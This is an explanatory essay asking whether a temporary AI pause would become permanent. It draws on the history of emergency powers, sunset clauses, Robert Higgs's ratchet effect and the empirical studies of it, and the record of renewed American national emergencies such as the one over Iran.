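# Emergency powers that outlast their crisis, and whether a temporary AI pause would become permanent

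## What would it mean for a temporary AI pause to become permanent?

In wars, epidemics and economic crises, governments often take powers that ordinary law denies them, and they usually promise to give those powers back once the danger has passed. Sometimes they do, but in other cases they renew the powers for decades or write them into ordinary law after the crisis has faded.

An AI pause is a halt or cap on the development of more capable AI systems, whether imposed by law or treaty or adopted voluntarily by companies. Its supporters, too, often describe it as temporary. People who expect great benefits from AI, in medicine for instance, doubt this and fear a permanent ban. Others have no particular hopes for AI but fear the standing authority that would have to police a pause. Many who want a pause worry instead that commercial or military pressure would end it before anyone had made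 the technology safe.

By late 2026, bills to ban superintelligent AI (roughly, AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks) had reached legislatures in the United States and the United Kingdom (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*), though none is law. One American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has rules in place. Sanders told the Senate on 2 December that AI "is a national emergency", and he plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027 (Faisal, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a National Emergency*). Campaigners and researchers have drafted treaties with similar aims. In September, major developers backed a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow the pace of AI development (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*),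 and some companies have briefly paused parts of their own work.

### Emergency powers, moratoria and sunset clauses

An emergency power is an authority that a government may use only during a declared or recognised crisis, and that ordinary law would not give it. *Examining Potential Reforms of Emergency Powers* (Goitein, 2022), testimony to Congress for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, gives the usual reasoning for this "temporary boost in power". Ordinary laws may be too weak for an unforeseen crisis, and changing them may take too long or damage principles that people want to keep. At least 172 countries have constitutions that provide for emergency rule. The American constitution has no separate emergency regime, so Congress writes most such powers in advance. For example, the Economic Stabilization Act of 1970 let the president control certain wages and prices. He had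 that authority for about three years before it expired automatically in 1974 (Congressional Research Service, *National Emergency Powers*, 2019).

A state of emergency is the legal condition that activates such powers. In South Africa the president declares one by proclamation. It lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and each extension can last at most three months. In the United States, declaring a national emergency gives the president access to more than 120 powers contained in various laws. Sanders's speech activated none of them, because only the president can declare a national emergency.

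Much emergency law is therefore permanent, although its powers can be used only during a declared emergency. Several AI proposals would work in roughly this way. Under a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In November three other members of Congress proposed what one of them called "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A shutdown order might last a few days while the power to issue it stayed in force for decades. Critics have asked who would decide that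 the danger was real. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that phrases like "serious and immediate danger" require judgment and set no measurable threshold.

An AI pause would more often be a moratorium, a suspension that its sponsors present as temporary, whether or not they set an end date. Local governments often impose moratoria, typically on building. Data centres are a current target. By Sanders's count, voters in 46 of the 47 communities that considered the question chose to halt or limit their construction.

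An emergency power frees the government from some of its usual limits, while a moratorium such as an AI pause restrains companies and citizens. The comparison is still useful because both come with a promise that they will end, and because computation is easy to move, so a moratorium on it would need enforcement. A serious AI pause would probably ban certain training runs and give governments the power, which few now have, to inspect chips and data centres.

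The standard legal device for keeping the promise is the sunset clause, a provision that ends a law, a power or a body on a set date unless somebody renews it. Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020), a short history of the device, gives Scotland's first Covid-19 act as an example. Most of the act was to expire after six months. The Scottish Parliament could extend it twice, by six months each time, so its own terms limited it to 18 months (though a parliament can always pass another act). Thomas Jefferson wanted something similar for all legislation. He held that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, his estimate of the length of a generation.

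### What happens if nobody acts

Jefferson lost that argument, and an ordinary statute stays in force until a later one repeals it. A speed limit still binds drivers thirty years later, even if no legislator has thought about it since. A sunset clause reverses this rule, so the statute lapses unless somebody renews it. Lawyers and economists call what happens if nobody acts the default, and a temporary measure can have either default.

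The choice determines which side needs a majority. Canada's Anti-terrorism Act of December 2001 gave the authorities new investigative powers that would expire in early 2007 unless both houses of Parliament voted to keep them. The government asked for three more years. The other parties, including the Liberals, who had been in office when the act passed, defeated the motion on 27 February 2007, and the powers expired on 1 March. If the powers had had no expiry date, they would have stayed in force unless their opponents won a vote to repeal them.

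A moratorium can also be written to continue until legislators end it. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would allow construction to resume only after Congress had passed laws that met a list of conditions, including one that expressly ended the moratorium. If Congress deadlocked, the moratorium would stay in place.

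How well automatic expiry guards against permanence depends on how hard it is to renew the powers. An American national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, so the person who holds the powers can extend them with a signature. Goitein found that renewal, which Congress had meant to be the exception, "has become the default". In January 2026 the president extended an energy emergency for another year without further explanation, according to Lawfare. Renewal was harder under Scotland's arrangement, which required a vote every six months and allowed only two extensions.

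Some emergency measures end when a condition is met rather than on a set date. For an AI pause, this would be a relaxation condition, a stated test that loosens or lifts the restriction once developers or regulators have met it. There is a decent case for conditions over dates, since the Congressional Research Service lists unknown duration among the defining features of an emergency, and any date a legislature picks at the start is a guess. But somebody has to certify that the condition holds. Everyone can see a flood recede, but the hazards of advanced AI look more like terrorism or a virus, and Prospect observes that emergency laws are more likely to outlast their sunsets when the enemy is invisible in this way. If no one is willing or able to declare the test passed, the pause stays in force, just as it would if it had been written to continue by default.

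### Three ways in which "temporary" can fail

The most obvious failure is endless renewal through a series of short, lawful extensions. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005, which created control orders for terrorism suspects, needed annual renewal and got it every year until another terrorism statute repealed it in December 2011. Only 13 members of the House of Commons attended the first renewal debate. An AI pause could continue in the same way, with legislators extending a two-year cap every second year because none of them wants to be responsible for lifting it.

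People who care about AI's benefits mainly fear that a temporary pause will become permanent. Even Sanders grants that AI, under democratic control, could help healthcare and scientific research. More of that help is lost with each renewal, and the loss is hard to see because nobody can point to the patient whom an uninvented drug would have saved. People who fear state power object that a government with an interest in its own emergency powers also judges whether the emergency continues. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, wrote that leaders who wish to rule by decree may find the temptation to exploit or invent crises irresistible. Still, a renewal at least gives opponents a set date to contest the pause.

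The ban could also end on time but leave behind its enforcement body, the agency or international organisation that inspects, monitors and punishes. Its staff, budget and legal powers do not disappear just because the activity is legal again. The economic historian Robert Higgs described a general pattern, the ratchet effect, in which government grows during a crisis and then shrinks only part of the way back. Even closing an agency may not end all its functions. Texas has a standing commission that reviews state agencies and recommends which to abolish. By 2023 legislators had abolished 95 on its advice, but in 53 of those cases they merged some of the functions into other agencies or transferred them.

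Somebody who mainly wants AI's benefits might accept this outcome, provided that the agency approved new systems reasonably fast. For somebody who fears unchecked state power, it may be the worst of the three, because a body that can monitor the country's large computers would remain after the danger that justified it had gone. In some proposals, though, the agency is meant to outlast the pause. Under the bill summarized in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause on advanced AI would end when a new cabinet-level agency is running and has established its rules. The agency would then go on monitoring frontier systems throughout their life. It would be odd to call that a broken promise, since nobody promised that the agency would close. Whether such an agency should exist is a reasonable but separate argument.

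Normalisation, the rewriting of an emergency power as permanent ordinary law, is harder to spot. France declared a state of emergency in November 2015 after attacks in Paris killed 130 people, and extended it five times. When the emergency ended in November 2017, lawmakers wrote many of its powers into ordinary law, according to the Transnational Institute's *When a Temporary State of Emergency becomes Permanent*. Anyone who counted only declared emergencies would wrongly conclude that France had given up those powers. The United Nations special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism identified both the spread of permanent states of emergency and the normalisation of exceptional powers within ordinary legal systems as problems. The rapporteur later urged governments, in the United Nations' *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2018), to dismantle their "permanent and de facto emergency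 structures".

Suppose a legislature adopts a stopgap limit on training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, and later copies the limit into a general AI statute. The limit now stays in force by default instead of expiring. Developers who hoped to resume no longer have a set date when the question will come up again. For civil libertarians, the powers remain in force without the safeguards that came with the emergency, such as the formal declaration and regular reports.

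Normalisation is not always an abuse, however. On Goitein's account, an emergency power is a stopgap that should end either with the crisis or once legislators have had time to amend the law in the usual way. A parliament that debates the matter calmly and keeps the part that worked has therefore done its job. Critics can fairly object when a parliament copies the emergency text into ordinary law without asking whether it would have passed such a law in quiet times.

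### When a long ban is the aim

A restriction that lasts a long time has not necessarily gone wrong, because some advocates want a permanent ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, announces a bill that would both "permanently ban" superintelligence and "temporarily pause" advanced AI development. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, also calls for a prohibition and does not present it as a pause. He could count a superintelligence ban that was still in force in 2060 as a success. But the pause on advanced AI would have failed by its sponsors' own standard if it were still in force then because the regulator had never finished its rules.

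So it is fair to compare what a measure does with what its sponsors said it would do, though their wording often leaves room for dispute. In March 2023 more than a thousand business leaders and researchers signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for "at least 6 months", which sets a minimum but no maximum. A later statement, whose supporters include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, along with strong public support. The statement doesn't specify how many scientists would have to agree or who would measure their agreement. A critic can read it as a permanent ban with conditions added to make it look temporary. A supporter can answer that the conditions are as loose as safety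 permits, and that the ban will be short if the science turns out to be easy. Better drafting could settle who measures the consensus, but not whether anyone will learn to control such a system, which is mostly what the critic and the supporter disagree about.

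## Do governments keep the power they gain in a crisis, and why?

Critics who expect a temporary ban to become permanent often have in mind Robert Higgs's ratchet effect, an idea he built from American history. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (Higgs 2012, first published in 1987), he asked how a federal government with few economic functions in 1900 had come to regulate so much of the economy by the 1980s. By conventional measures, such as spending as a share of national output, the government had become three to six times as large. Higgs thought these figures understated the change, and much of the later argument is about whether he was right.

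### Higgs's ratchet, stage by stage

In *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change*, Higgs (1985) drew the process as a graph of the logarithm of government's size against time, so that the slope gives the rate of growth. The line climbs gently in normal times (precrisis normality), rises steeply when a crisis begins (expansion), levels off while the crisis lasts (maturity), and drops when it ends (retrenchment). It then resumes its gentle climb from a higher point (postcrisis normality). For the episode to count as a ratchet, the retrenchment has to be real but incomplete, so that government ends up larger than it would have been had it kept growing at its old pace, and the gap has to last at least until the next crisis.

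An invented example shows why that last condition matters. A government of size 100 that grows by 2% a year would reach about 108 after four peaceful years. If a war instead raises it to 150 and it falls to 120 by the end of those four years, it is 11% above the old path. If it then grows at 2% again, it stays 11% above that path permanently. If it grows at 1.5%, the gap closes in about 21 years. Historians can't observe how the government would have grown without the war, so they have to estimate it, and a small change in the estimate can determine whether they find a ratchet.

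Higgs thought crises caused only part of government's growth, and assumed that slower forces were also driving it. He raised the possibility that crises keep those forces going, since wartime may have accustomed people to the high taxes that later paid for the welfare state.

Higgs's explanation of the expansion stage is less familiar than the ratchet itself. A government at war must spend more, but it does not obviously have to conscript anybody, since it could raise taxes and pay soldiers enough to recruit them. Higgs argued that governments prefer commands because taxes are visible. A voter can read the figure on a tax bill, and a newspaper can add up the total. The cost of a draft, a price ceiling or an order that gives arms makers first claim on steel is much harder to add up. In a crisis the public wants quick action and asks fewer questions, so officials have more freedom than usual,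 and they use it to choose the methods that hide the costs.

Higgs admitted that the usual defence of commands might sometimes be right, since in a large enough war, buying everything on the open market could cost more than taxes could raise. His argument still matters for an AI pause, which consists almost entirely of commands. Apart from the inspectors' salaries, the cost of a pause is the value of the systems that nobody builds, which does not appear in any budget. By Higgs's reasoning, a pause should therefore meet less public resistance than an equally costly programme funded by taxpayers, although the AI companies can calculate their own losses.

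### The American cases

Higgs argues that a crisis was not enough by itself to make government grow, and cites the depression of 1893 to 1896. Unemployment reached 18%, and jobless men marched on Washington to demand federal relief. President Grover Cleveland refused because he thought the Constitution left such matters to local government and private charity. He also kept the country on the gold standard. Government spending per person rose by an average of 3.3% a year in the 1890s, against 12.1% in the 1930s, when the slump was worse but not four times worse. Higgs attributes the difference to beliefs. By the 1910s many intellectuals and business leaders had come to favour an active federal government, so they were ready to accept one in the next emergency.

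Congress began giving the president powers before the United States entered the First World War. The National Defense Act of 1916 let him place compulsory orders with factories, at a price the secretary of war considered reasonable, and seize any plant whose owner refused. *Crisis and Leviathan by Robert Higgs* (Lanke, 2014) reproduces a short passage from an army appropriations act of about fifty pages, passed the same summer. The passage let the president take over transport systems in wartime, and sixteen months later the government used it to take over the railways.

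The act that returned the railways to their owners in 1920 also created a board to mediate railway labour disputes, so the government kept a role in the industry. Other wartime measures lay dormant. In 1917 Congress gave the president authority over dealings in gold and foreign exchange. Franklin Roosevelt relied on that authority in March 1933, in peacetime, to close the country's banks, the first of several steps that took the United States off the gold standard for good.

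People also copied wartime measures they believed had worked. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender of the 1930s, followed the model of the War Finance Corporation. In 1918 a wartime labour board supported workers' right to organise and bargain collectively without interference from employers. Congress wrote nearly the same rights into its industrial recovery act of 1933. When the Supreme Court struck that act down two years later, Congress passed them again in the National Labor Relations Act.

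The Second World War produced the widest controls. In April 1943 a presidential order brought virtually every wage and price under federal control. The government quickly dismantled much of this system after the war, as Higgs acknowledged. But the income tax stayed at a scale hard to imagine before the war, and in 1948 Congress passed a new peacetime draft law.

### Why the retreat stops short

One explanation is that agencies defend themselves. Their staff want to keep their jobs, their clients want to keep the service, and officials know more about the programme than anyone who might propose to close it. Higgs accepted this as a partial explanation, but doubted that it could explain why judges changed their reading of the Constitution or why voters with no stake in an agency put up with it.

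Private beneficiaries can be more effective than civil servants at defending emergency measures. During the Second World War a hundred firms received two-thirds of the government's war business, and General Motors alone received 8%. Higgs, in a passage Lanke quotes, explains that the armed forces wanted reliable goods fast and big companies could supply them. He saw no conspiracy in this. The contractors became a powerful lobby during the Cold War, helped by the retired officers they hired. A prohibition creates fewer private beneficiaries. The firms it stops have good reason to organise against it, and its natural defenders are the inspectors and perhaps any competitors it shelters.

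Courts can also preserve an emergency measure by approving it. In 1916 Congress raised railway wages to avert a national strike, and the Supreme Court upheld the act by five votes to four. In 1934 the Court drew on that ruling when it allowed Minnesota to suspend mortgage foreclosures during the Depression. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that an emergency does not create power but may provide the occasion for using it. Although the Minnesota law was temporary, the precedent had no end date. The four dissenting judges warned that governments would gradually encroach further on private contracts, and Higgs thought events had proved them right.

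Higgs gave most weight to beliefs, and compared political learning to the way engineers improve a technology by using it. Officials who run price controls get better at running them, while nobody learns how the market would have managed. Citizens notice that elections still take place and churches stay open, so earlier warnings about tyranny seem exaggerated. Some people find good careers in the new system. After a few years, many who accepted the controls as a necessary evil no longer mind them much. Higgs added that Americans credited wartime planning with victory in 1918 and the New Deal with recovery in the 1930s. He thought the second belief was false, though many economists would disagree with him.

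Two British economists, Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman, had described something similar in 1961, which they called the displacement effect, using figures on public spending in the United Kingdom. They argued that in ordinary times people have a settled idea of how much tax is tolerable, and this holds spending down even when voters would like more services. During a war, people accept higher taxes. By the time peace comes they are used to paying them, and the government can spend the money on something else, often on social needs that the war brought to public attention.

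American figures from the 1940s fit the displacement effect rather well. Federal revenue reached 19.6% of national output in 1943, and after the war it fluctuated between 14.5% and 18.1%, well above its pre-war level. Federal transfers to households and others fell from 2% of output in 1940 to under 1% in 1943, then settled around or above 5% as money that had funded the war went to benefits. Some of that increase would probably have come anyway, as the social insurance schemes of the 1930s matured. The displacement effect concerns how much a government can raise and spend. The ratchet covers that too, but Higgs cared more about what a government has the authority to order people to do, and a government's spending and authority can change separately.

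### Who takes the blame

Powers also persist because the people who could end them have careers to protect. If a minister lifts a security measure a month before an attack, newspapers will connect the two events, even if the measure would have made no difference. A minister who keeps the same measure for five years too long rarely faces similar blame, because the harm is spread thinly across many people and no single event exposes the mistake. A cautious politician may therefore renew a measure they privately think is useless.

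The asymmetry is worst when the danger never clearly ends. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) expected terrorist attacks to recur because technology now lets a small group cause devastation where nobody expects it. If he was right, an attack will eventually follow almost any official's decision to relax a measure.

This argument from incentives is plausible, but a clean test of it is hard to find. It also doesn't hold when a measure hurts large numbers of people every day and they know the cause, because they then blame the government for keeping the measure. A government that kept food rationing for five unnecessary years, for example, would face complaints. That may help explain why the American price controls ended so quickly after 1945 while the less noticeable legal changes stayed.

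An AI pause with a relaxation condition would put unusual pressure on whoever had to certify that the condition was met. If a system that a regulator had cleared then caused a disaster, everybody would know who had approved it. An unnecessary pause could also bring blame, because some of its costs would be concentrated on a handful of rich companies, which would easily identify who was responsible.

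### What the cross-country statistics show

Higgs studied one country's history, so the pattern he found may be an accident. Economists have since looked for it in data on many countries over many years, but their results do not agree very well.

Bjørnskov and Rode (2019), in *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets*, come closest to supporting him. They compared what left-wing and right-wing governments did after crises of economic growth in 69 countries between 1975 and 2015. Government size and regulation rose more when the left was in office. They also found some evidence that certain crisis policies tend to become permanent whichever party governs next.

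Earlier versions of the study made a stronger claim. *And Yet It Grows* (Bjørnskov and Rode, 2016) used data from 68 countries up to 2010 and reported clear evidence of ratchets in every policy area. A summary, *And Yet It Grows. Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets* (2017), traces the growth mainly to government consumption, transfers and subsidies. In the most severe crises, governments across the political spectrum spent and regulated more, though left-wing governments did so most. Right-wing governments that took office later did not reverse the increases, and cuts seemed possible only during long periods of economic growth. The journal version, which added one country and five years of data, reported "some evidence" instead of "clear evidence". Findings often weaken in this way, but the change suggests that the ratchet is not large enough to show up clearly in every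 analysis.

Even the role of ideology is disputed. During the last two crises, left-wing governments ran tighter fiscal policies than right-wing ones, according to an article on The Loop, a political science blog.

A second project has produced a different result each time. *Crises and Government* (Bologna and Young, 2014) examined 70 countries from 1966 to 2010, using crisis dates from the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, and measured how the size and scope of government had changed five and ten years after a crisis. Government tended to shrink after banking crises and grow after defaults on foreign debt. In the journal version, *Crises and government* (2016), most effects were statistically insignificant, meaning that chance could easily account for them. The main exception was that countries had less regulation ten years after an inflation or currency crisis than before it,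 contrary to Higgs. A book chapter, *Crises and government* (2018), then reported that government grew after currency crises, and grew more over ten years than over five.

The last two findings can both be true, since a state may deregulate while it spends more. But anyone who cites this work for or against the ratchet should say which version they mean. In both of the first two versions, countries that spent more time in crisis over forty years had weaker legal systems and less secure property rights. The cause could run in either direction, because a country with weak courts is probably more prone to crises.

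An older theory predicts the opposite of a ratchet. Many economists have argued that crises make deregulation easier because they expose what is wrong with the economy and make the public more willing to accept painful remedies. Lenders such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) may also insist on reform. Some studies support this theory. One from 2003 found that severe inflation and growth crises led to more liberalisation, as measured by an index of economic freedom.

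*Policies in Hard Times* (Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues, 2021) tested that theory on 70 countries between 1973 and 2006. It used seven indices of how free different parts of an economy are from government control, each running from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more freedom. It compared countries in the five years from the start of a financial crisis with other countries and times, adjusting for each country's usual level and for worldwide trends. These are its estimates for the four areas where crises mattered most. An asterisk marks an effect that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

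| Area | All countries | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments for foreign trade | −0.040* | −0.022 | −0.072* |
| Banking | −0.036* | −0.019 | −0.077* |
| Securities markets | −0.021 | −0.004 | −0.064* |
| Movement of capital | −0.050* | −0.028 | −0.080* |

Across all countries, the three clear effects are 6% to 9% of the average index value. So state control rose somewhat after crises, mostly in autocracies. Crises had no clear effect on agriculture, tariffs, or telecommunications and electricity in either group.

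Gokmen and colleagues think autocrats fear being overthrown, so they tighten control to please business allies. The researchers suggest that in democracies, political instability at home and IMF pressure from abroad push policy in different directions, so it stays where it is. The estimates for democracies are all negative, and statistical noise could be obscuring a modest effect. Five years is also a short period for judging whether a change is permanent. *Crises, Reforms and Ideology*, by Fidrmuc and Mayes, likewise found little evidence that crises bring reforms.

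These studies make it hard to believe that crises routinely enlarge government. Whether it grows or shrinks seems to depend on the kind of crisis, the kind of regime and what the economist chooses to measure. But the studies are a weaker test of Higgs's argument than they look. He found the biggest effects in two world wars and the Great Depression, whereas all of these panels begin in 1966 or later. Most of the crises in them are bank failures, defaults and bouts of inflation, which don't lead governments to conscript armies.

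### The dispute over trend lines

Longer series from single countries do include the wars, but researchers dispute which increases in spending count as permanent. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, examined American federal spending since 1800 and found four apparent ratchets, at the Civil War, the two world wars and the Depression. He then adjusted for war-related spending and for the tendency of each year's figure to resemble the last, which can make a temporary increase look permanent. Only the ratchets at the First World War and the Depression clearly remained. Both occurred close to a point early in the twentieth century when the underlying growth rate of spending changed. Holcombe concluded that the real puzzle was why government grew so much faster in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth.

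A defender of Higgs can reply that the crises changed the growth rate. Hanke and Higgs (2001), in *Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet*, said that crises shift the trend line upwards. But a single change of slope near a world war and a depression doesn't show that the crises caused it. Something else, such as the income tax or the spread of the vote, could have raised the growth rate at about the same time, and we could not distinguish the two explanations from the spending series alone.

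Sweden is a poor test of whether governments grow without war. It stayed out of both world wars, but it armed itself so heavily during the Second World War that government's share of output rose by 25 percentage points, compared with 35 in the United States. The economist Tyler Cowen had used Sweden, which built one of the largest governments in the rich world, to argue that most government growth would have happened without war. His colleague Bryan Caplan found this convincing for years, until he saw the wartime figures, which he discussed on Econlib (2014).

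Cowen answered in the comments that this weakened Higgs's case, since Swedish spending had returned to its long-run path after the spike. Caplan, looking at the same chart, thought that the path itself had bent upwards in the 1930s and that the retreat after 1945 was only partial. Higgs joined in and complained that the discussion had little to do with what he had claimed. Cowen seems to be right about the war, but the 1930s are harder to reconcile with his view. In his encyclopedia article *Government Spending*, Tullock concluded that economists do not really know why governments have grown.

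### What spending data miss

Higgs's main defence, in *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, is that his critics measure the wrong thing because economists keep mistaking a thesis about the power and scope of government for one about its budget. His example is a generation of lawyers and academics who served in Washington during the Second World War. They went home with contacts, habits and a taste for power, and they shaped American foreign policy for decades, an influence that no statistical series records.

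A government's power can grow while its spending falls or barely changes. A government that drafts soldiers, for example, can pay them less than volunteers would demand, so its budget is smaller than it would otherwise be, but its power over young men is much greater. The authority over gold that Congress granted in 1917 cost almost nothing in the years when no president used it, and a law that let officials inspect every large data centre in a country would cost a tiny fraction of national spending. Budget figures are good evidence about taxes, transfers and the size of armies, but we can learn very little from them about whom the state may search, detain or forbid to work.

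Other counts also have faults. Hall and Yonk (2025), in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, point out that the Federal Register, which publishes American regulations, grew from about 9,500 pages in 1950 to 90,402 in 2023. Federal employment rose only from 1.9 million to 3 million over roughly the same period, so it fell relative to population. Page counts are also crude, because repealing a rule adds pages too: the agency has to print the repeal. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect*, a study of the Covid-19 pandemic, instead compiles the regulatory restrictions in force in each American state between 2018 and 2020. That is closer to what Higgs meant, though three years of data can capture the rise far better than any retreat.

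His defence risks making the ratchet thesis hard to test. If the true legacy lies in people's minds, so that neither falling spending nor a short-lived agency counts against the thesis, it is difficult to say what would. The thesis is easiest to defend where it names a particular power and a particular later use of it, as with the gold authority.

Hall and Yonk were introducing a symposium in *The Independent Review*, whose publisher also reissued Higgs's book, so the symposium's contributors start out sympathetic to him. One of the papers, *The Nuclear Ratchet* by Coyne and Hall, nevertheless deals with a large reversal. It explains the American nuclear arsenal as the product of two overlapping crises, the Second World War and then the Cold War. The stockpile began to shrink in the mid-1960s, long before the Cold War ended, and has since fallen from about 31,000 warheads to fewer than 4,000.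 Coyne and Hall stress ideology as a constraint on government, both in this reduction and in the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

This is consistent with Higgs's theory, because if beliefs decide how far government retreats, a public that comes to dislike a weapon can make the retreat go further. But military planners also had practical reasons to want fewer warheads, including more accurate missiles and, later, treaties with Moscow. And the government's authority over nuclear weapons has shrunk much less than the arsenal. The laboratories are still there, and the president alone can still order a launch.

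In the same symposium, Ryan Yonk and Alec Stamm extend the ratchet to two countries. They argue that since the 1970s, each expansion of government in the United States or China has served as a crisis for the other, so neither government gets a calm period in which to shrink. Another paper examines Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed a Covid-19 vaccine into production. Federal funding for the vaccines and the partnerships between agencies both continued after the emergency ended. This partly fits the ratchet pattern, but it is hard to compare with the draft, because buying vaccines coerces people only through taxes.

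### Is there a mechanism?

The economist Warren Samuels objected to the whole framework. He thought that Higgs had relied on a particular ideological picture of law and the economy, misjudged how much command every economy contains, and neglected rival explanations. The point about command is serious because courts and police also use force when they protect property, so a new labour law may replace one kind of coercion with another instead of adding to the total. Cleveland, whom Higgs presents as a model of restraint, sent troops against striking workers in Chicago in 1894. In a passage that Lanke quotes, Higgs sees no inconsistency in this, because the ideology of the time made an exception for keeping order. That describes the ideology fairly, but a historian measuring the size of the state still has to decide whether to count the troops.

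After the attacks of September 2001, civil libertarians urged judges to resist new security powers, arguing that every emergency leaves the executive a little stronger. The best-known legal critique of this theory is *Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule, 2003), which argues that the theory identifies no mechanism that would prevent the powers from being reversed. If a frightened legislature can grant a power, a calm one can presumably withdraw it. Posner and Vermeule also found it implausible that people who consent to emergency powers would fail to foresee the lasting effects that civil libertarians foresee so easily.

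Posner and Vermeule thought that technological and demographic change explained the long growth of executive power better than a string of emergencies did. They also pointed out that individual rights may have expanded over the same period, which a ratchet against liberty would not produce.

Long before the critique, Higgs had suggested several things that could keep a power in place, including agencies, contractors, precedents and changed beliefs. The asymmetry of blame is another. None of these makes reversal impossible, but each makes a power harder to withdraw than it was to grant, which is enough for a ratchet in Higgs's sense. Still, the critique shows that this difficulty has to be demonstrated case by case. Some legislators clearly foresee the problem, since they write sunset clauses, and the Canadian Parliament let its anti-terrorism powers lapse in 2007 without much trouble.

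Posner and Vermeule also asked whether ratchets, if they exist, are bad. In *Emergencies and political change*, part of a later exchange with the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, Posner welcomed the way emergencies can free a country from a stale status quo. In the same exchange, Posner and Vermeule made what is probably their most useful suggestion, that Americans backed tighter security after 2001 because an attack could evidently kill thousands of people, rather than the hundreds estimated earlier, which made precautions worth more than anyone had thought. If so, a measure might outlast the crisis simply because it was a good idea that nobody had previously had reason to adopt. Vermeule (2008) accepted that executives usually gain authority in an emergency, but asked whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them.

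This is close to Higgs's own account of beliefs, in which people also learn from a crisis and keep the power because of what they have learned. The two accounts disagree about whether what people learn is true. That can't be settled with statistics on the size of government, because the data would look the same whether the power was kept as a wise precaution or out of bad habit. A sunset clause that falls due once the fear has faded would be a better test.

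## Which emergency powers outlasted their emergencies, and which ended?

In 1973 the United States Senate set up a committee to end the national emergency that Harry Truman had declared in December 1950, during the Korean War. It was originally called the Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency, according to the final report of the Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies (1976), but four national emergencies were in force. The other three were Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933 and two that Richard Nixon had declared, in 1970 over a postal strike and in 1971 over the balance of payments.

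None of the four had an expiry date, so each would continue until a president ended it by proclamation or Congress ended it by statute. Presidents had also found new uses for them. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson relied on Truman's Korean emergency to restrict American investment abroad.

Congress finally took an interest after several scandals. Goitein, interviewed by Becky Little for History.com, points to Watergate, the bombing of Cambodia and COINTELPRO, an FBI programme against domestic political groups, all of which came to light around the same time. The *National Emergencies Act* (1976) gave the four old emergencies two more years and made new ones expire after a year unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the 90 days before each anniversary. It also let Congress end an emergency early by a majority vote in both houses, without the president's signature.

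The Supreme Court removed that means in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa. An immigration judge let him stay, but the House of Representatives overruled the judge by a vote of its own, as the immigration statute allowed. The Court held that Congress cannot change people's legal rights by a vote that bypasses the president. The same reasoning applied to emergencies, so in 1985 Congress amended the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. With every member voting, ending an emergency used to take 218 representatives and 51 senators. If the president vetoes the resolution, it now takes 290 and 67.

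In 2019, Donald Trump declared an emergency on the Mexican border to pay for a wall. Both houses of Congress voted twice that year to end it, but Trump vetoed both resolutions, and neither veto was close to being overturned. Joe Biden ended the emergency on his first day in office, and Trump reinstated it on the first day of his second term. A president who used a declared emergency to halt AI development could also veto resolutions to end that emergency.

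### Iran, renewed since 1979

Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. Iran freed the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency.

Many US national emergencies remain in force. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. Presidents had declared or renewed 47 of them within the previous year, and another six may also have been in force. *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2019) reports a Congressional Research Service count of 30 in force in February 2019. Of the 34 emergencies on the Brennan Center's list that had clearly ended, presidents ended 32, Congress ended one, and one expired.

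Renewal takes very little effort. The U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies* reprints the 2024 notice that extended the emergency over the September 2001 attacks for another year on the grounds that "the terrorist threat continues". An emergency may continue even after a missed deadline. A second Iran emergency, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, but the government then continued it.

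Most American emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions on foreigners, so these numbers are less alarming than they look. The emergency over Nicaragua ended in 1990 after the Sandinistas lost an election, and the one over South Africa ended in 1991 as apartheid was collapsing. The dispute with Iran continues, and the renewals of that emergency partly reflect it. The renewals of the 2003 Iraq emergency are harder to explain this way. Barack Obama cancelled its main provisions in 2014 but left the emergency in place, and the latest renewal on the list dates from May 2026.

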